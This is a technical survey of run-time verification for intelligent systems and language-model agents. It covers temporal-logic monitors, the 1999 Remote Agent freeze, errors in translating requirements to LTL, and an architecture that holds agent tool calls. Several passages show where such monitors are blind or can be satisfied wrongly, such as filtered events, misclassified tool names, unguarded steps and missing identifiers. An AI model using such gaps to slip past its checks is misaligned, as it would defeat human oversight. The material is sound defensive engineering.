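# Run-time verification and validation of knowledge and reasoning in interacting intelligent components

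## What is checked while a system runs, and why checking beforehand is not enough

Run-time verification and validation means checking a computer system while it operates, in addition to checking it before release. The idea comes from ordinary software engineering, where a small program monitors a larger one and reports when it breaks a rule. There is more to check in intelligent systems because they derive facts that no designer entered, choose plans based on those facts, and sometimes alter their own rules. If a fact is false or an inference is poor, the system can take a harmful action even though every line of its program works as written. Such systems include rule-based expert systems, planning software for robots and spacecraft, cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment) and agents built on language models.

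### An incident-response system

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) uses the example of a system that responds to faults in other computers. The system sorts an incident by urgency, obtains approval for a repair, collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the current state that operators can restore), carries out the repair and sends a report to an outside address. The order of these steps matters because the repair is destructive. In the demonstration, a small language model picks the next operation and ordinary program functions execute it.

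Each part of such a system that holds knowledge, reasons or acts is a component, such as the diagnostic routine, the language model or the repair tool. Designers put some of the knowledge in, such as the list of servers and the rule that repairs need approval. Other knowledge, called synthetic knowledge, arises only while the system runs. For example, the diagnostic component might read a log and conclude that a full disk stopped the database. The procedure that led from the log to the conclusion is the component's reasoning mechanism, which might be a set of if-then rules, a search through possible causes or a language model.

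The term comes from the design engineer Imre Horváth, whose *Sympérasmology* (2020) applied "synthetic system knowledge" to everything a system knows in order to function, including what engineers built into it from human knowledge. He called the part that is "conjectured, inferred, constructed, or otherwise derived" during operation *sympérasma*, Greek for "conclusion", and expected it to become dominant. Run-time checking mainly concerns this derived knowledge. Horváth also distinguished non-ampliative mechanisms, such as lookup and classification, from ampliative ones, such as learning and abstraction. In logic, reasoning is ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond its premises, so that true premises do not guarantee a true conclusion. Horváth uses the term more loosely and includes deduction among the ampliative mechanisms. Diagnosis is ampliative in the strict sense, because a full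 disk would explain why the database is not responding, but so would a failed network card.

To check any of this, a program needs a record of events. An event is one recorded occurrence, for example "approval granted for incident 12". In Ferrando's formal model, an event has an identifier, the source that reported it, a kind, a time and some data. A trace is the finite sequence of events so far, in the order they were delivered, which may differ from the order of their timestamps. A property is a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether a trace meets it. A monitor reads the events as they occur and returns a verdict on the property: satisfied, violated or not yet decided.

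A monitor has a set of states *Q*, an initial state *q*₀ and two functions. When an observation *σ* arrives while the monitor is in state *q*, the transition function gives the next state, *q′* = *δ*(*q*, *σ*), and the verdict function gives the verdict, *λ*(*q′*). The monitor therefore needs to store only the information about the trace that the property depends on. For the property "approval and a checkpoint both come before the first repair", it is enough to store whether approval has come, whether a checkpoint has come, and the current verdict.

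| Event | Approval seen | Checkpoint seen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sorted | no | no | not yet decided |
| Approval granted | yes | no | not yet decided |
| Diagnostics collected | yes | no | not yet decided |
| Checkpoint saved | yes | yes | not yet decided |
| Repair requested | yes | yes | satisfied |
| Report sent | yes | yes | satisfied |

Without the checkpoint, the monitor would have reported "violated" at the repair request, and no later event could have changed that verdict. The same monitor would also report "satisfied" if the diagnosis were wrong and the repair wiped a healthy machine. Ferrando states that his architecture checks visible operations and does not verify a model's reasoning. Knowledge and inference therefore need additional checks.

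### Verification, validation, testing and proof

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether the system and the requirements themselves suit the purpose and the situation. A run can pass verification and still fail validation, as a limit in Ferrando's experiments shows. His monitor permits a repair only if approval came within the last six recorded steps and the checkpoint within the last three. He varied the two ages in 35 cases, and the monitor permitted the repair exactly when both were within their limits. Suppose the system obtains approval on Friday evening, stalls over the weekend, resumes on Monday morning and requests the repair five steps after the approval. The monitor permits the repair, so the run passes verification. It fails validation because the limit was meant to ensure that someone had recently judged the repair safe,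 and the approval is sixty hours old. Ferrando calls the limits illustrative and notes that monitoring freshness in physical time would require timestamps.

Both activities can take place before or after release. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, arrange the methods on a rough scale of strength and required expertise. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. Static analysis inspects the source code without running it. Model checking searches every reachable state of the program, or more often of a simplified model of it, for a path that breaks a property. Theorem proving derives the property mathematically. Menzies and Pecheur place run-time monitoring between testing and static analysis. It needs little computing power and can handle very large systems. *RV4JaCa* (2022), a paper on monitoring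 multi-agent systems, explains that this is because the monitor analyses only what the running system produces and does not simulate all possible executions.

Run-time verification overlaps with testing. Researchers attached monitors to test runs of the 35,000-line controller of NASA's K9 planetary rover and found a flaw in how it interpreted plans. Monitors can also analyze a stored trace after a run, but only a monitor that keeps up with the execution can trigger a recovery in time.

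### Proper, suitable, dependable

Checks on a single piece of knowledge or a single inference can be ordered by three questions: whether it is proper (correctly formed), suitable (fit for this purpose and situation), and dependable (something the system can rely on over time).

Suppose a component concludes that a full disk stopped the database. The conclusion is proper if the readings support it, the component's rules license the step, and it contradicts nothing else the component holds. Contradictory or circular rules would cause problems here. The conclusion is suitable if it concerns the right server and leads to a repair that makes sense there. Deleting old logs is the usual fix for a full disk, but it is the wrong fix on a machine that keeps logs for auditors, even if the diagnosis is sound. The conclusion is dependable if others of its kind continue to be right as the servers change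 and the component revises its own rules. Some adaptive systems address this problem by testing each change before adopting it. Checking that a conclusion is proper is mostly verification, while checking that it is suitable is mostly validation. Checking that it is dependable requires doing both repeatedly.

The division is a way to order the material, not an established classification. Horváth's 2020 paper touches on its subject by listing six domains in which researchers should study system knowledge: its dependability, forms, generation, operational power, composability and advancement. The paper does not define dependability, and it leaves open how anyone could verify, validate and consolidate such knowledge. Its list of the ways in which knowledge can be imperfect is more useful in practice, and includes incompleteness, ambiguity, contradiction, misclassification and uncertainty. A program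 can find a contradiction by inspecting the knowledge a component holds, but finding a misclassification requires comparing that knowledge with the world, and some of that comparison has to wait until the system is in use.

### Why checks before release fall short

The oldest difficulty is the number of possible situations. Menzies and Pecheur point out that an intelligent program contains responses to a very large range of inputs, that its internal state is huge and depends on its history in complex ways, and that several parts may run at once. A test suite exercises a small share of this, and testers can hardly tell how small. To check his monitor against an independently written program, Ferrando generated all 1,554 sequences of one to four events from an alphabet of six. Sequences of up to ten events would number more than 72 million, even without variation in data or timing. Model checkers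 search far larger spaces than testers do, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Analysts then simplify the model and may leave out a detail that matters.

Designers also do not know the environment in which the system will work. For example, spacecraft operators cannot know the exact conditions on board at each moment, so an autonomous controller receives goals and composes its own command sequences, some of which nobody has tried. The incident-response system has a similar problem when it hands a task to an agent run by another organisation. The task may continue where the local operators can neither see nor stop it.

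Engineers also cannot check in advance the knowledge that a system will acquire after release. They can examine its reasoning mechanism beforehand, but an ampliative mechanism that works correctly can still draw a false conclusion from incomplete readings. *Towards Designing Next-Generation Cyber-Physical Systems Part 1* (Horváth, 2026) describes a move from closed systems, which are complete at design time, to open systems that make decisions at run time and use knowledge they generate themselves. It is a position paper, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built, but an agent that keeps notes from one task and acts on them in the next already fits the description.

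Language models add randomness because they usually sample their output, so the same request can lead to different behaviour. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a framework for checking the procedures that tool-using agents follow, shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. The runs had identical prompts and final answers but different traces. A tester who compared only the answers would pass both runs and learn little about the steps a third would take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the way these models plan. They use statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference, so a fluent plan may still put its steps in a forbidden order.

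Checks made before the system runs are still needed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of a whole pipeline as impractical at present if the pipeline contains a large language model, but it treats run-time verification as a complement to other assurance methods, not a replacement.

### The Remote Agent experiment

In May 1999 NASA gave an artificial-intelligence program control of Deep Space 1, a probe about 60 million miles from Earth. The program, Remote Agent, consisted of interacting components much like those of the incident-response system. A planner turned goals into a schedule of activities. An executive carried out the schedule by issuing commands. A diagnostic component, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of it, identified faults and proposed recoveries.

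The team had tested the Remote Agent extensively for a year, according to Menzies and Pecheur. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that work on the simpler testbeds had exposed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. Realistic tests were scarce, however. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), reports that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the testbeds closest to the real spacecraft. They therefore chose a few baseline scenarios and tried variations around them, mostly on cheaper simulators.

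Remote Agent took control at 11:04 Pacific time on 17 May. According to the laboratory's statement, reprinted in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the team noticed at seven the next morning that the command to shut down the ion engine had not appeared. Remote Agent's executive had frozen, but the other components and the spacecraft were healthy. Havelund and colleagues attribute the freeze to a missing critical section, a stretch of code during which no other thread (a part of the program that runs alongside others) may intervene. Under rare timing, two threads each waited for an event that only the other could supply. That timing had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level tests.

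The same pattern had appeared two years earlier in a different part of the executive. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues built a 500-line model of part of the program and checked it with the model checker SPIN, which found five errors. One involved a background process that keeps the system's records consistent. After finding the records in order, the process checks a counter for changes made in the meantime and, if there are none, decides to sleep. If a change arrives after that decision but before the process is asleep, the process misses the wake-up signal and stays asleep while the records are inconsistent.

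The flight team stopped the run with about 70 percent of the objectives achieved, and within days designed a six-hour scenario that covered the rest. This allowed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to issue a release titled *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). The team also wrote a patch, but the mission declined to send it because nobody had tested it enough and the fault was unlikely to recur, so the second run flew with the fault still in the code.

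The Remote Agent case is strong evidence against relying on testing alone. It is weaker evidence against checking beforehand in general, because a model checker did find the fault pattern in the one area where engineers applied it, and after the flight a separate team with no access to the debugging found the actual fault by similar means. The fault was in the scheduling of threads, not in Remote Agent's knowledge or inferences, so a better diagnostic model would not have prevented it. It came to light because an expected event did not occur, and a monitor can report such an absence only if the property it checks includes a deadline.

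### From rule bases to language-model agents

In the 1980s, builders of expert systems began using programs to search their rule bases for conflicts and gaps before putting them to use. Run-time verification became a field around 2000, partly through the work of NASA researchers who had worked on Remote Agent, and got its name from a 2001 workshop. Its early tools, such as Temporal Rover and Java PathExplorer, monitored conventional programs for violations of formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time. Agents built on language models have attracted a new group of researchers since about 2024, as these agents gained access to outside tools. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on these agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a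 task. The evidence is still new, and they gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

### One run at a time

A monitor checks only the runs it observes, not every run the system could produce, so Menzies and Pecheur conclude that its results remain uncertain however many runs it has observed. A monitor for frozen threads, attached to Remote Agent throughout those 300 hours of tests, would have correctly reported nothing, but that result would have been useless for predicting the flight. A monitor does check the actual system in its actual surroundings, rather than a simplified model, but it can check only what the trace records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of recorded attacks on agents, concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace contains as on what the specification language can express.

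Some techniques can warn of errors that did not occur in the observed run but could under different timing. Menzies and Pecheur describe algorithms that do this by looking for suspicious patterns among threads, such as two threads using the same data without protection. These algorithms also raise false alarms, since some of the orderings they warn about can never happen.

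## Writing a requirement as a property and turning it into a monitor

Someone responsible for the incident-response system might write the rule "A repair needs a recent approval and a recent checkpoint". A colleague would understand this, but a program cannot check it until someone has settled what counts as an approval, whether the rule applies when the system requests a repair or when it completes one, and how old an approval can be and still count as recent.

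Writing a requirement as a property starts with listing the yes-or-no facts it depends on, called atomic propositions. In Ferrando's incident-response system, "approval" and "checkpoint" are true at the step when the operation completes successfully. "Repair" is true earlier, when the system requests the repair, because a monitor that waited for completion could not prevent the repair. Ordinary application code determines whether an approval is valid, so a claim of approval in the language model's output does not make "approval" true.

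### Linear temporal logic

The usual notation for rules about order is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at each step of a trace. It combines atomic propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to other steps:

- X *p* ("next *p*"): *p* is true at the next step.
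- *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*"): *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that.
- F *p* ("eventually *p*"): *p* is true now or at some later step. This is short for "true U *p*".
- G *p* ("always *p*"): *p* is true now and at every later step. This is short for ¬F¬*p*.
- O≤*k* *p* ("once within the last *k* steps"): *p* is true now or was true at one of the *k* steps before. This past-time operator is an addition to Pnueli's original set.

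The rule about repairs then becomes:

G (repair → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint))

Whenever the system requests a repair, an approval must have completed at most six steps earlier and a checkpoint at most three steps earlier. The formula is true at any step without a repair request. Ferrando chose the limits of six and three as examples.

Past-time operators suit permissions, because whether a repair is allowed depends only on what has happened by the time it is requested. Obligations need future-time operators, as in G (repair → F report), which means that every repair is eventually followed by a report.

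### Safety, liveness and the three verdicts

Any requirement in LTL is a safety property, a liveness property or a combination of the two. A safety property rules something out, such as a repair without approval. Every infinite trace that violates it begins with a finite stretch, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can make the property true. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as the report after a repair. Every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it, so the report may still come no matter how long it has been missing.

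A monitor has only the finite trace so far, whereas LTL formulas are interpreted over infinite traces. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore defines the verdict on a finite trace *u* by considering every infinite continuation *σ*. A formula *φ* is "satisfied" if it is true on *uσ* for every *σ*, "violated" if it is false on *uσ* for every *σ*, and "not yet decided" otherwise. With only two verdicts, a monitor would have to count undecided traces as passes or failures, and an operator who read "pass" could not tell whether the verdict was final or the next event might reverse it.

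| Property | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always *p* (G *p*) | yes, at the first step without *p* | no |
| Eventually *p* (F *p*) | no | yes, at the first step with *p* |
| Always eventually *p* (G F *p*) | no | no |
| *p* until *q* (*p* U *q*) | yes, if a step has neither before *q* arrives | yes, at the first step with *q* |

Let *p* be "the database responds". A single failure refutes "always *p*", and a single response confirms "eventually *p*". "Always eventually *p*" means that after every outage, however long, the database responds again. No number of responses can confirm this, because the next outage may be permanent, and no outage observed so far can refute it, because the database may still respond.

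A property is monitorable if, after any finite trace, some continuation would still lead to "satisfied" or "violated". "Always eventually *p*" is not monitorable, because no finite trace can satisfy or violate it. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a collection of patterns common in specifications of real systems, and 43 of the monitors could only ever output "not yet decided".

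The usual remedy is to add a deadline. "A report follows every repair within 20 steps" is a safety property, because 20 steps without a report after a repair violate it. But the deadline must be measured by a count that keeps advancing even if the monitored component stops. When Remote Agent's executive froze, a deadline measured in the executive's events would never have expired, because there were no new events to count.

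Some tasks also have a definite end, which can settle whether an open obligation was met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces and splits the undecided verdict in two, according to whether the trace would pass or fail if it stopped now. If the agent has made a repair but not yet sent the report, the verdict is "currently violated". The agent can still send the report, but if the session ends first, the violation becomes final. The final verdict is useful for judging a finished run, but it comes too late for the monitor to intervene.

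Monitors can check more than safety properties, contrary to a common belief. "Eventually *p*" is monitorable, and so are some properties that an infinite run can satisfy or violate without any finite prefix showing which. Suppose a server must either stay in normal mode forever, or run in normal or degraded mode until an operator takes over. A monitor can confirm this rule once the operator takes over, and refute it if the server leaves both modes before then. But a server that runs in degraded mode forever breaks the rule, one that runs in normal mode forever keeps it, and the monitor reports "not yet decided" at every step of both runs. When a monitor never reports a violation during an infinite run, the property holds if it is a safety property, but a rule like this one may still have been broken.

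### The approval-and-checkpoint guard

The rule about repairs is a safety property that refers only to the past, so a monitor needs just two counters to check it. One holds the number of steps since the last approval, the other the number since the last checkpoint, and both start at "none". At each step the monitor does the following:

1. Add one to each counter that holds a number.
2. If an approval has just completed, set the approval counter to zero. If a checkpoint has just completed, set the checkpoint counter to zero.
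3. If the system is requesting a repair, permit it if the approval counter is at most 6 and the checkpoint counter is at most 3. Otherwise reject it.

In Ferrando's system, each request is one step and each successful completion is another, so a failed call takes one step and a successful call takes two. The table starts from the completion of an approval.

| Step | Event | Approval age | Checkpoint age | Answer |
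|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval completed | 0 | none | |
| 2 | Diagnostics requested, call fails | 1 | none | |
| 3 | Checkpoint requested | 2 | none | |
| 4 | Checkpoint completed | 3 | 0 | |
| 5 | Repair requested | 4 | 1 | permit |
| 6 | Repair completed | 5 | 2 | |
| 7 | Diagnostics requested, call fails | 6 | 3 | |
| 8 | Second repair requested | 7 | 4 | reject |

A repair request at step 7 would still have passed, because the approval and the checkpoint were both exactly at their age limits. The count depends on which events reach the monitor. If someone filtered out the diagnostic calls to save computing time, the approval would appear five steps old and the checkpoint three steps old at the second repair request, and the monitor would permit the repair.

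The monitor's memory does not grow with the length of the run. An approval seven steps old counts the same as no approval, so the first counter needs only eight values (0 to 6, and "none or too old") and the second only five. The monitor therefore has at most 40 states. Ferrando gave the formula to Reelay, an existing tool for monitoring temporal logic, rather than writing the counters by hand. His full formula also forbids reports that contain secrets, and checking that part requires no memory.

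The monitor re-evaluates the part of the formula inside G ("always") at each step. The complete formula would be permanently violated at step 8. An auditor needs that permanent verdict, but a gate that relied on it would also reject a third repair that followed a new approval and a new checkpoint. Ferrando's monitor permits the third repair, and a separate record keeps the earlier violation. How the system should respond to a rejection is a separate decision.

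### Generating a monitor from a formula

For other formulas a program can construct the monitor. The method of Bauer and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take the formula *φ* and its negation ¬*φ*.
2. For each, build a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the infinite traces on which the formula is true.
3. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace.
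4. Turn each automaton into a deterministic machine that reads finite traces and checks whether a marked state is still within reach.
5. Run the two machines side by side. If the machine for ¬*φ* has no marked state left, the verdict is "satisfied". If the machine for *φ* has none left, it is "violated". If both have one, it is "not yet decided".
6. Merge the pair into a single machine and reduce it to the smallest number of states.

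One example is a fault in C++ programs, which can start a new thread before they have finished initialising the objects it needs. The rule is ¬spawn U init, "no thread starts until initialisation is complete". The monitor combines two automata, one for the rule and one for its negation. Before either event, both automata can continue and the verdict is open. If initialisation comes first, the automaton for the negation gets stuck, and the rule is satisfied whatever happens later. If a thread starts first, the automaton for the rule gets stuck, and the rule is violated. The combined machine has four states, which minimisation reduces to three, one for each verdict.

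In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This seems to matter little in practice, since for the 54 monitorable formulas in the pattern collection, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

A monitor built this way reports a violation at the earliest step at which one is certain. Some other algorithms report it later or never, because their result depends on how the formula is written. For example, G (*p* ∨ X false) means the same as G *p*, since "false" is not true at any step. But an algorithm that follows the written form would report the violation one step late, and for G (*p* ∨ F false), which also means G *p*, it would never report one. Nobody would write these formulas on purpose, but a program that translates requirements might produce something similar. A delay of one step matters if that step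 is a destructive repair, because the report would come too late to prevent it.

### When to use another logic

Basic LTL handles yes-or-no facts and the order of steps. Requirements that involve clock time, particular objects, continuous measurements or chance need other logics.

| Requirement | Logic | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone approved the repair within the past four hours | metric temporal logic | time limits based on timestamps |
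| Every repair has an approval for the same incident | first-order temporal logic | variables that stand for incidents, servers or users |
| After an alarm, the disk cools to below 50 °C within ten minutes and stays there for an hour | signal temporal logic | quantities that vary continuously |
| The probability that a repair leads to data loss stays below 1 percent | probabilistic computation tree logic | probabilities of future events |

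The metric version would have stopped the earlier Monday-morning repair that relied on Friday's approval.

The first-order version matters when several incidents are open at once. Basic LTL treats "approval" as a single proposition, so an approval for one incident would also permit a repair for another. An engineer who knows all the incidents in advance can run a separate monitor for each. Otherwise, the monitor has to create a record for each new incident, so its memory use grows with the number of incidents. TP-DejaVu is one tool for monitoring traces with this much data.

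Probabilistic requirements are the hardest to monitor, because no single run can refute a statement about probability. Even if a repair destroys data, the risk of that happening may have been below 1 percent beforehand. A monitor therefore needs a model of how the system behaves. ProbGuard, a tool for language-model agents, learns such a model from earlier runs and intervenes when the predicted risk is too high, so the accuracy of its warnings depends on the model. This approach is still rare. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 13 rely on some form of temporal logic and only one on a probabilistic method.

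A requirement that limits a number can be written in basic LTL if the counting is done outside the formula. Xiao and colleagues keep counters, for example for the number of calls to a tool, and compare each counter with its limit at every step. The formula uses only the yes-or-no result. "At most three repairs per session" can therefore be written in basic LTL, where monitors are smaller and easier to test than in a richer logic.

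### Errors in translating requirements

A monitor can be built from a formula mechanically, using a method that has been proven correct. There is no such proof for translating the written requirement into a formula, a step that Dantas and colleagues call the bottleneck for language-model agents. Many projects now use a language model for this translation. It usually produces a formula with correct syntax but the wrong meaning, which is worse than an obvious error because the resulting monitor runs without reporting an error.

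The best-known measurement concerns planning problems rather than temporal logic. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate English descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that tells a planning program the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The test converted each answer and a reference answer into graphs, added all the facts that the goal implies, and counted the answer as correct if the graphs matched apart from the names of the objects. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent described the task in the text. The best model after additional training, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2 percent.

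These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they partly reflect one mistake. The models often added object types that the supplied domain file did not allow, apparently because similar problems in their training data had them. When Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, accuracy rose considerably. The lasting result is the gap between how many of the generated problems a planner can solve and how many are the right problem.

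*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have not closed the gap. Its pipeline accepts a problem only if it parses, fits the domain file, leads to a valid plan and passes a language model's comparison with the original text. If a check fails, the model receives the errors and can try again, for up to three attempts in all. Acceptance was often high, but agreement with the reference problems varied more. Most runs used the small model gpt-4.1-mini both to write the problems and to criticise them, so it may have missed its own misreadings. Runs with gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7 showed the same pattern. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because in several domains the comparison with the reference problems covered only structure, and two people can write the same problem in different ways.

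The published figures for temporal logic itself come from older or smaller models. On the benchmark in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula equivalent to the correct one in 8.3 percent of cases, and in 14.7 percent after seeing five examples. Its syntax was correct in 67.4 and 78.2 percent of cases respectively. Most of its errors were proposition names that did not match the ones it had been given or did not exist. In the incident-response system, such a formula would refer to "authorised" when the events contain only "approval". *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar checks and relevant examples to small models. These raised Mistral-7B's rate of valid syntax from 10.0 to 92.8 percent, but its rate of correct meaning only from 7.1 to 38.5 percent. Current frontier models probably do better. A list of permitted names easily catches a misspelt proposition, but someone has to test the formula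 to find a wrong limit or operator.

### Testing a formula

The following procedure works for formulas by people as well as by models.

1. Have a program check that the formula can be true and that it can be false. If it can never be true, the monitor will reject every run, and if it can never be false, the monitor will detect nothing. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, which removes contradictory and trivial formulas from a benchmark.
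2. Translate the formula back into English by fixed rules, so that G *p* becomes "always *p* holds", and show the result to the person who wrote the requirement. The study *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain its own formula instead. This reads better, but a model may explain what the requirement meant and not what the formula means.
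3. Write short traces from the original sentence, without looking at the formula, and mark each as one to accept or reject. Include a normal run, a run for each missing event, events in the wrong order, ages exactly at each limit and one step beyond, a valid request after a rejected one, and a run that ends early.
4. Run the monitor on each trace and compare its answer with the expected one after every step, not only at the end.
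5. For each mismatch, find out whether the formula, the expected answer or the requirement itself is at fault.

Suppose a model translates the requirement "no repair before approval" as ¬repair U approval, which appears to match it word for word. The monitor uses LTL for finite traces and gives a final answer when the session ends.

| Trace | Expected | Formula's answer |
|---|---|---|
| approval, repair | accept | accept |
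| repair, approval | reject | reject |
| incident sorted, report sent | accept | reject |
| approval, repair, repair | unclear | accept |

The third trace shows an error in the formula. "Until" in LTL requires that the approval eventually come, so the formula rejects a session in which nobody approved a repair and the system did not attempt one. G (repair → O approval), where O without a limit means "now or at some earlier step", avoids this error. The fourth trace shows a gap in the requirement, whose author never decided whether one approval covers two repairs. No translator could have settled that, so the question has to go back to the author.

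Handwritten traces cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so it helps to add a systematic comparison. Ferrando, for example, checked his monitor against an independent program on 1,554 traces of up to four steps. The traces combined completed approvals, completed checkpoints, neutral steps, repair requests, and requests to send a report with or without a secret. The two programs gave the same verdict at every step of every trace, a total of 5,910 comparisons.

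Ferrando points out that this is not a proof for traces of unlimited length. It also does not test the age limits, because in a trace of four steps no approval or checkpoint can be more than three steps old, which is within both limits. A monitor that ignored the age limits and accepted any earlier approval and checkpoint would have given the same 5,910 verdicts. Only the 35 cases mentioned earlier test the limits, with approvals up to eight steps old and checkpoints up to five.

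For a guard this small, engineers could also prove that the two versions always agree. If both are finite-state machines, a program can run them side by side through every pair of states they can reach together and check that their answers match. The proof would show only that both programs implement the same formula. If the author of the requirement meant four hours and the formula has six steps, both programs will give the same wrong answers.

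## Deciding what the monitors must be able to see

A monitor with the right formula gives wrong answers if the events it depends on never reach it, or reach it with the wrong content. Handwritten test traces do not reveal this problem, because they contain exactly the events their author had in mind. The builders of the incident-response system therefore must find out where each fact in the formula first appears, what reports it, and whether anything can still stop the operation at that point.

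### Where evidence arises

| Source | What an event can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | the prompt and the operation the model chose | whether the operation ran |
| State change | a new value in the memory that components share | what justified the new value |
| Tool call | the arguments and the result | effects that the tool does not report |
| Message to another agent | the task handed over and later status updates | what the other agent does in between |
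| Sensor | a reading, such as a disk's temperature | whether the sensor works |

Many teams already collect some of this. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, describes observability tools, which gather metrics, logs and traces from running agents. In one of its sample log entries, a planning agent has split a refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund service and a verification. The entry is evidence of a plan, but a monitor needs events from the policy check and the refund call to confirm that the call took place and that the check came first.

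### Watching an operation and holding it

AgenticRV, the architecture that Ferrando built for the incident-response example, has two kinds of event. A decision event comes from a decision boundary, where the operation waits for the monitors to respond. An observation event reports activity without delaying it. AgenticRV works with LangGraph, a framework for building an agent as a graph of steps. It also works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which they use to delegate tasks to one another.

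| | AgenticRV can hold | AgenticRV can only watch |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | the start of a run, explicit state updates, guarded tools | steps inside the graph, model calls, the route taken |
| MCP | requests to tools and data sources | results and errors |
| A2A | outgoing messages, task and cancellation requests | status updates, finished work, failures |

A monitor may be unable to hold an operation even when the event is labelled "before". If an MCP connection is configured only for observation, the monitor can see the request but cannot hold it. Some events may also be missing from the trace. AgenticRV records model calls only from components that support LangGraph's callbacks. Ferrando's demonstration contacted its model over a plain web connection, so its trace contains no model events. Their absence did not affect the results because the properties concerned tools.

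The repair therefore has to be a guarded tool. If a step inside the graph ran the repair command directly, the monitor might not receive an event until the step ended, after the repair had wiped the disk.

### From an event to a verdict

AgenticRV processes each event as follows:

1. An adapter, a piece of code written for one source, puts the event into a common form. The adapter contains no rules about what is allowed.
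2. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may receive. It can also discard the event.
3. An abstraction converts those fields into the monitor's input, such as a list of true-or-false values for a temporal monitor or plain text for a content filter. It too can discard the event.
4. The monitor updates its state and gives a verdict in its own terms, which AgenticRV translates into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error".
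5. A decision manager combines the verdicts of all the monitors and selects a reaction that the adapter supports, such as allowing or blocking the operation.

When the system requests a repair, the projection for the temporal monitor passes on up to 17 fields and withholds four that contain raw data. The abstraction reads the tool's name, the stage of the call and five true-or-false fields that the application has already checked, then sets "repair" to true. Engineers can add another property over the same fields without changing the adapter, but they have to write the abstraction themselves. In Ferrando's example, the abstraction takes 57 lines of code, with 15 more to classify reports and 76 to connect the Reelay monitor.

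Nothing in the architecture checks that an abstraction is correct. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes one that misclassified tools. It sorted them into classes such as "destructive" and "approval" by looking for fragments of words in their names. The fragment "ack" matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and some functions that only read data counted as approvals. With such an abstraction, a call to "get_confirmation_status" could satisfy the rule about repairs although nobody had approved anything. The researchers corrected both errors. In a separate check, their keywords gave the same class as a human labeller for 47 of 54 tool names.

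### The condition for sufficient observation

Whether a monitor receives enough information has an exact definition. Let *H* be the set of histories that can occur in a deployment, and let *b*(*τ*) be the correct answer for a history *τ*. Let obs(*τ*) be the sequence of inputs that remains after projection and abstraction. Ferrando calls the observation sufficient if, for all histories *τ* and *τ′* in *H*:

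obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ′*) ⟹ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ′*)

If two histories look the same to the monitor, the property must have the same answer on both. A monitor that is always right can exist only under this condition, and the proof is short:

- Suppose a monitor always gives the correct answer. Its answer depends only on its inputs, so it gives the same answer for any two histories with the same inputs. Since both answers are correct, the correct answers are the same.
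- Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each sequence of inputs, take any history that produces it and give the correct answer for that history. It does not matter which history we take, because all those that produce the same inputs have the same correct answer.

The second half shows that the inputs contain enough information, but it does not provide a program that computes the answer. The condition also depends on the deployment and the question. If only one incident can ever be open, the monitor does not need incident identifiers. If the question is only whether the system has broken a rule, the inputs need not distinguish "satisfied" from "not yet decided".

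Suppose a rule requires every report on an incident to have an earlier approval for the same incident, and someone removes the identifiers to simplify the monitor's input.

| History | Correct answer | Input with identifiers | Input without identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for A, report on A | permit | approval A, report A | approval, report |
| Approval for A, report on B | reject | approval A, report B | approval, report |

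Without identifiers, the two histories give the monitor the same input even though their correct answers differ, so the condition fails. A better formula or more memory would not help. The monitor could reject both reports to be safe, but it would then block a legitimate one.

Ferrando tested this case by routing approvals through LangGraph and reports through MCP, so neither adapter alone had all the evidence. Seven scenarios contained eight requests to send a report, six unsafe and two legitimate. A second monitor checked the destination and text of every report.

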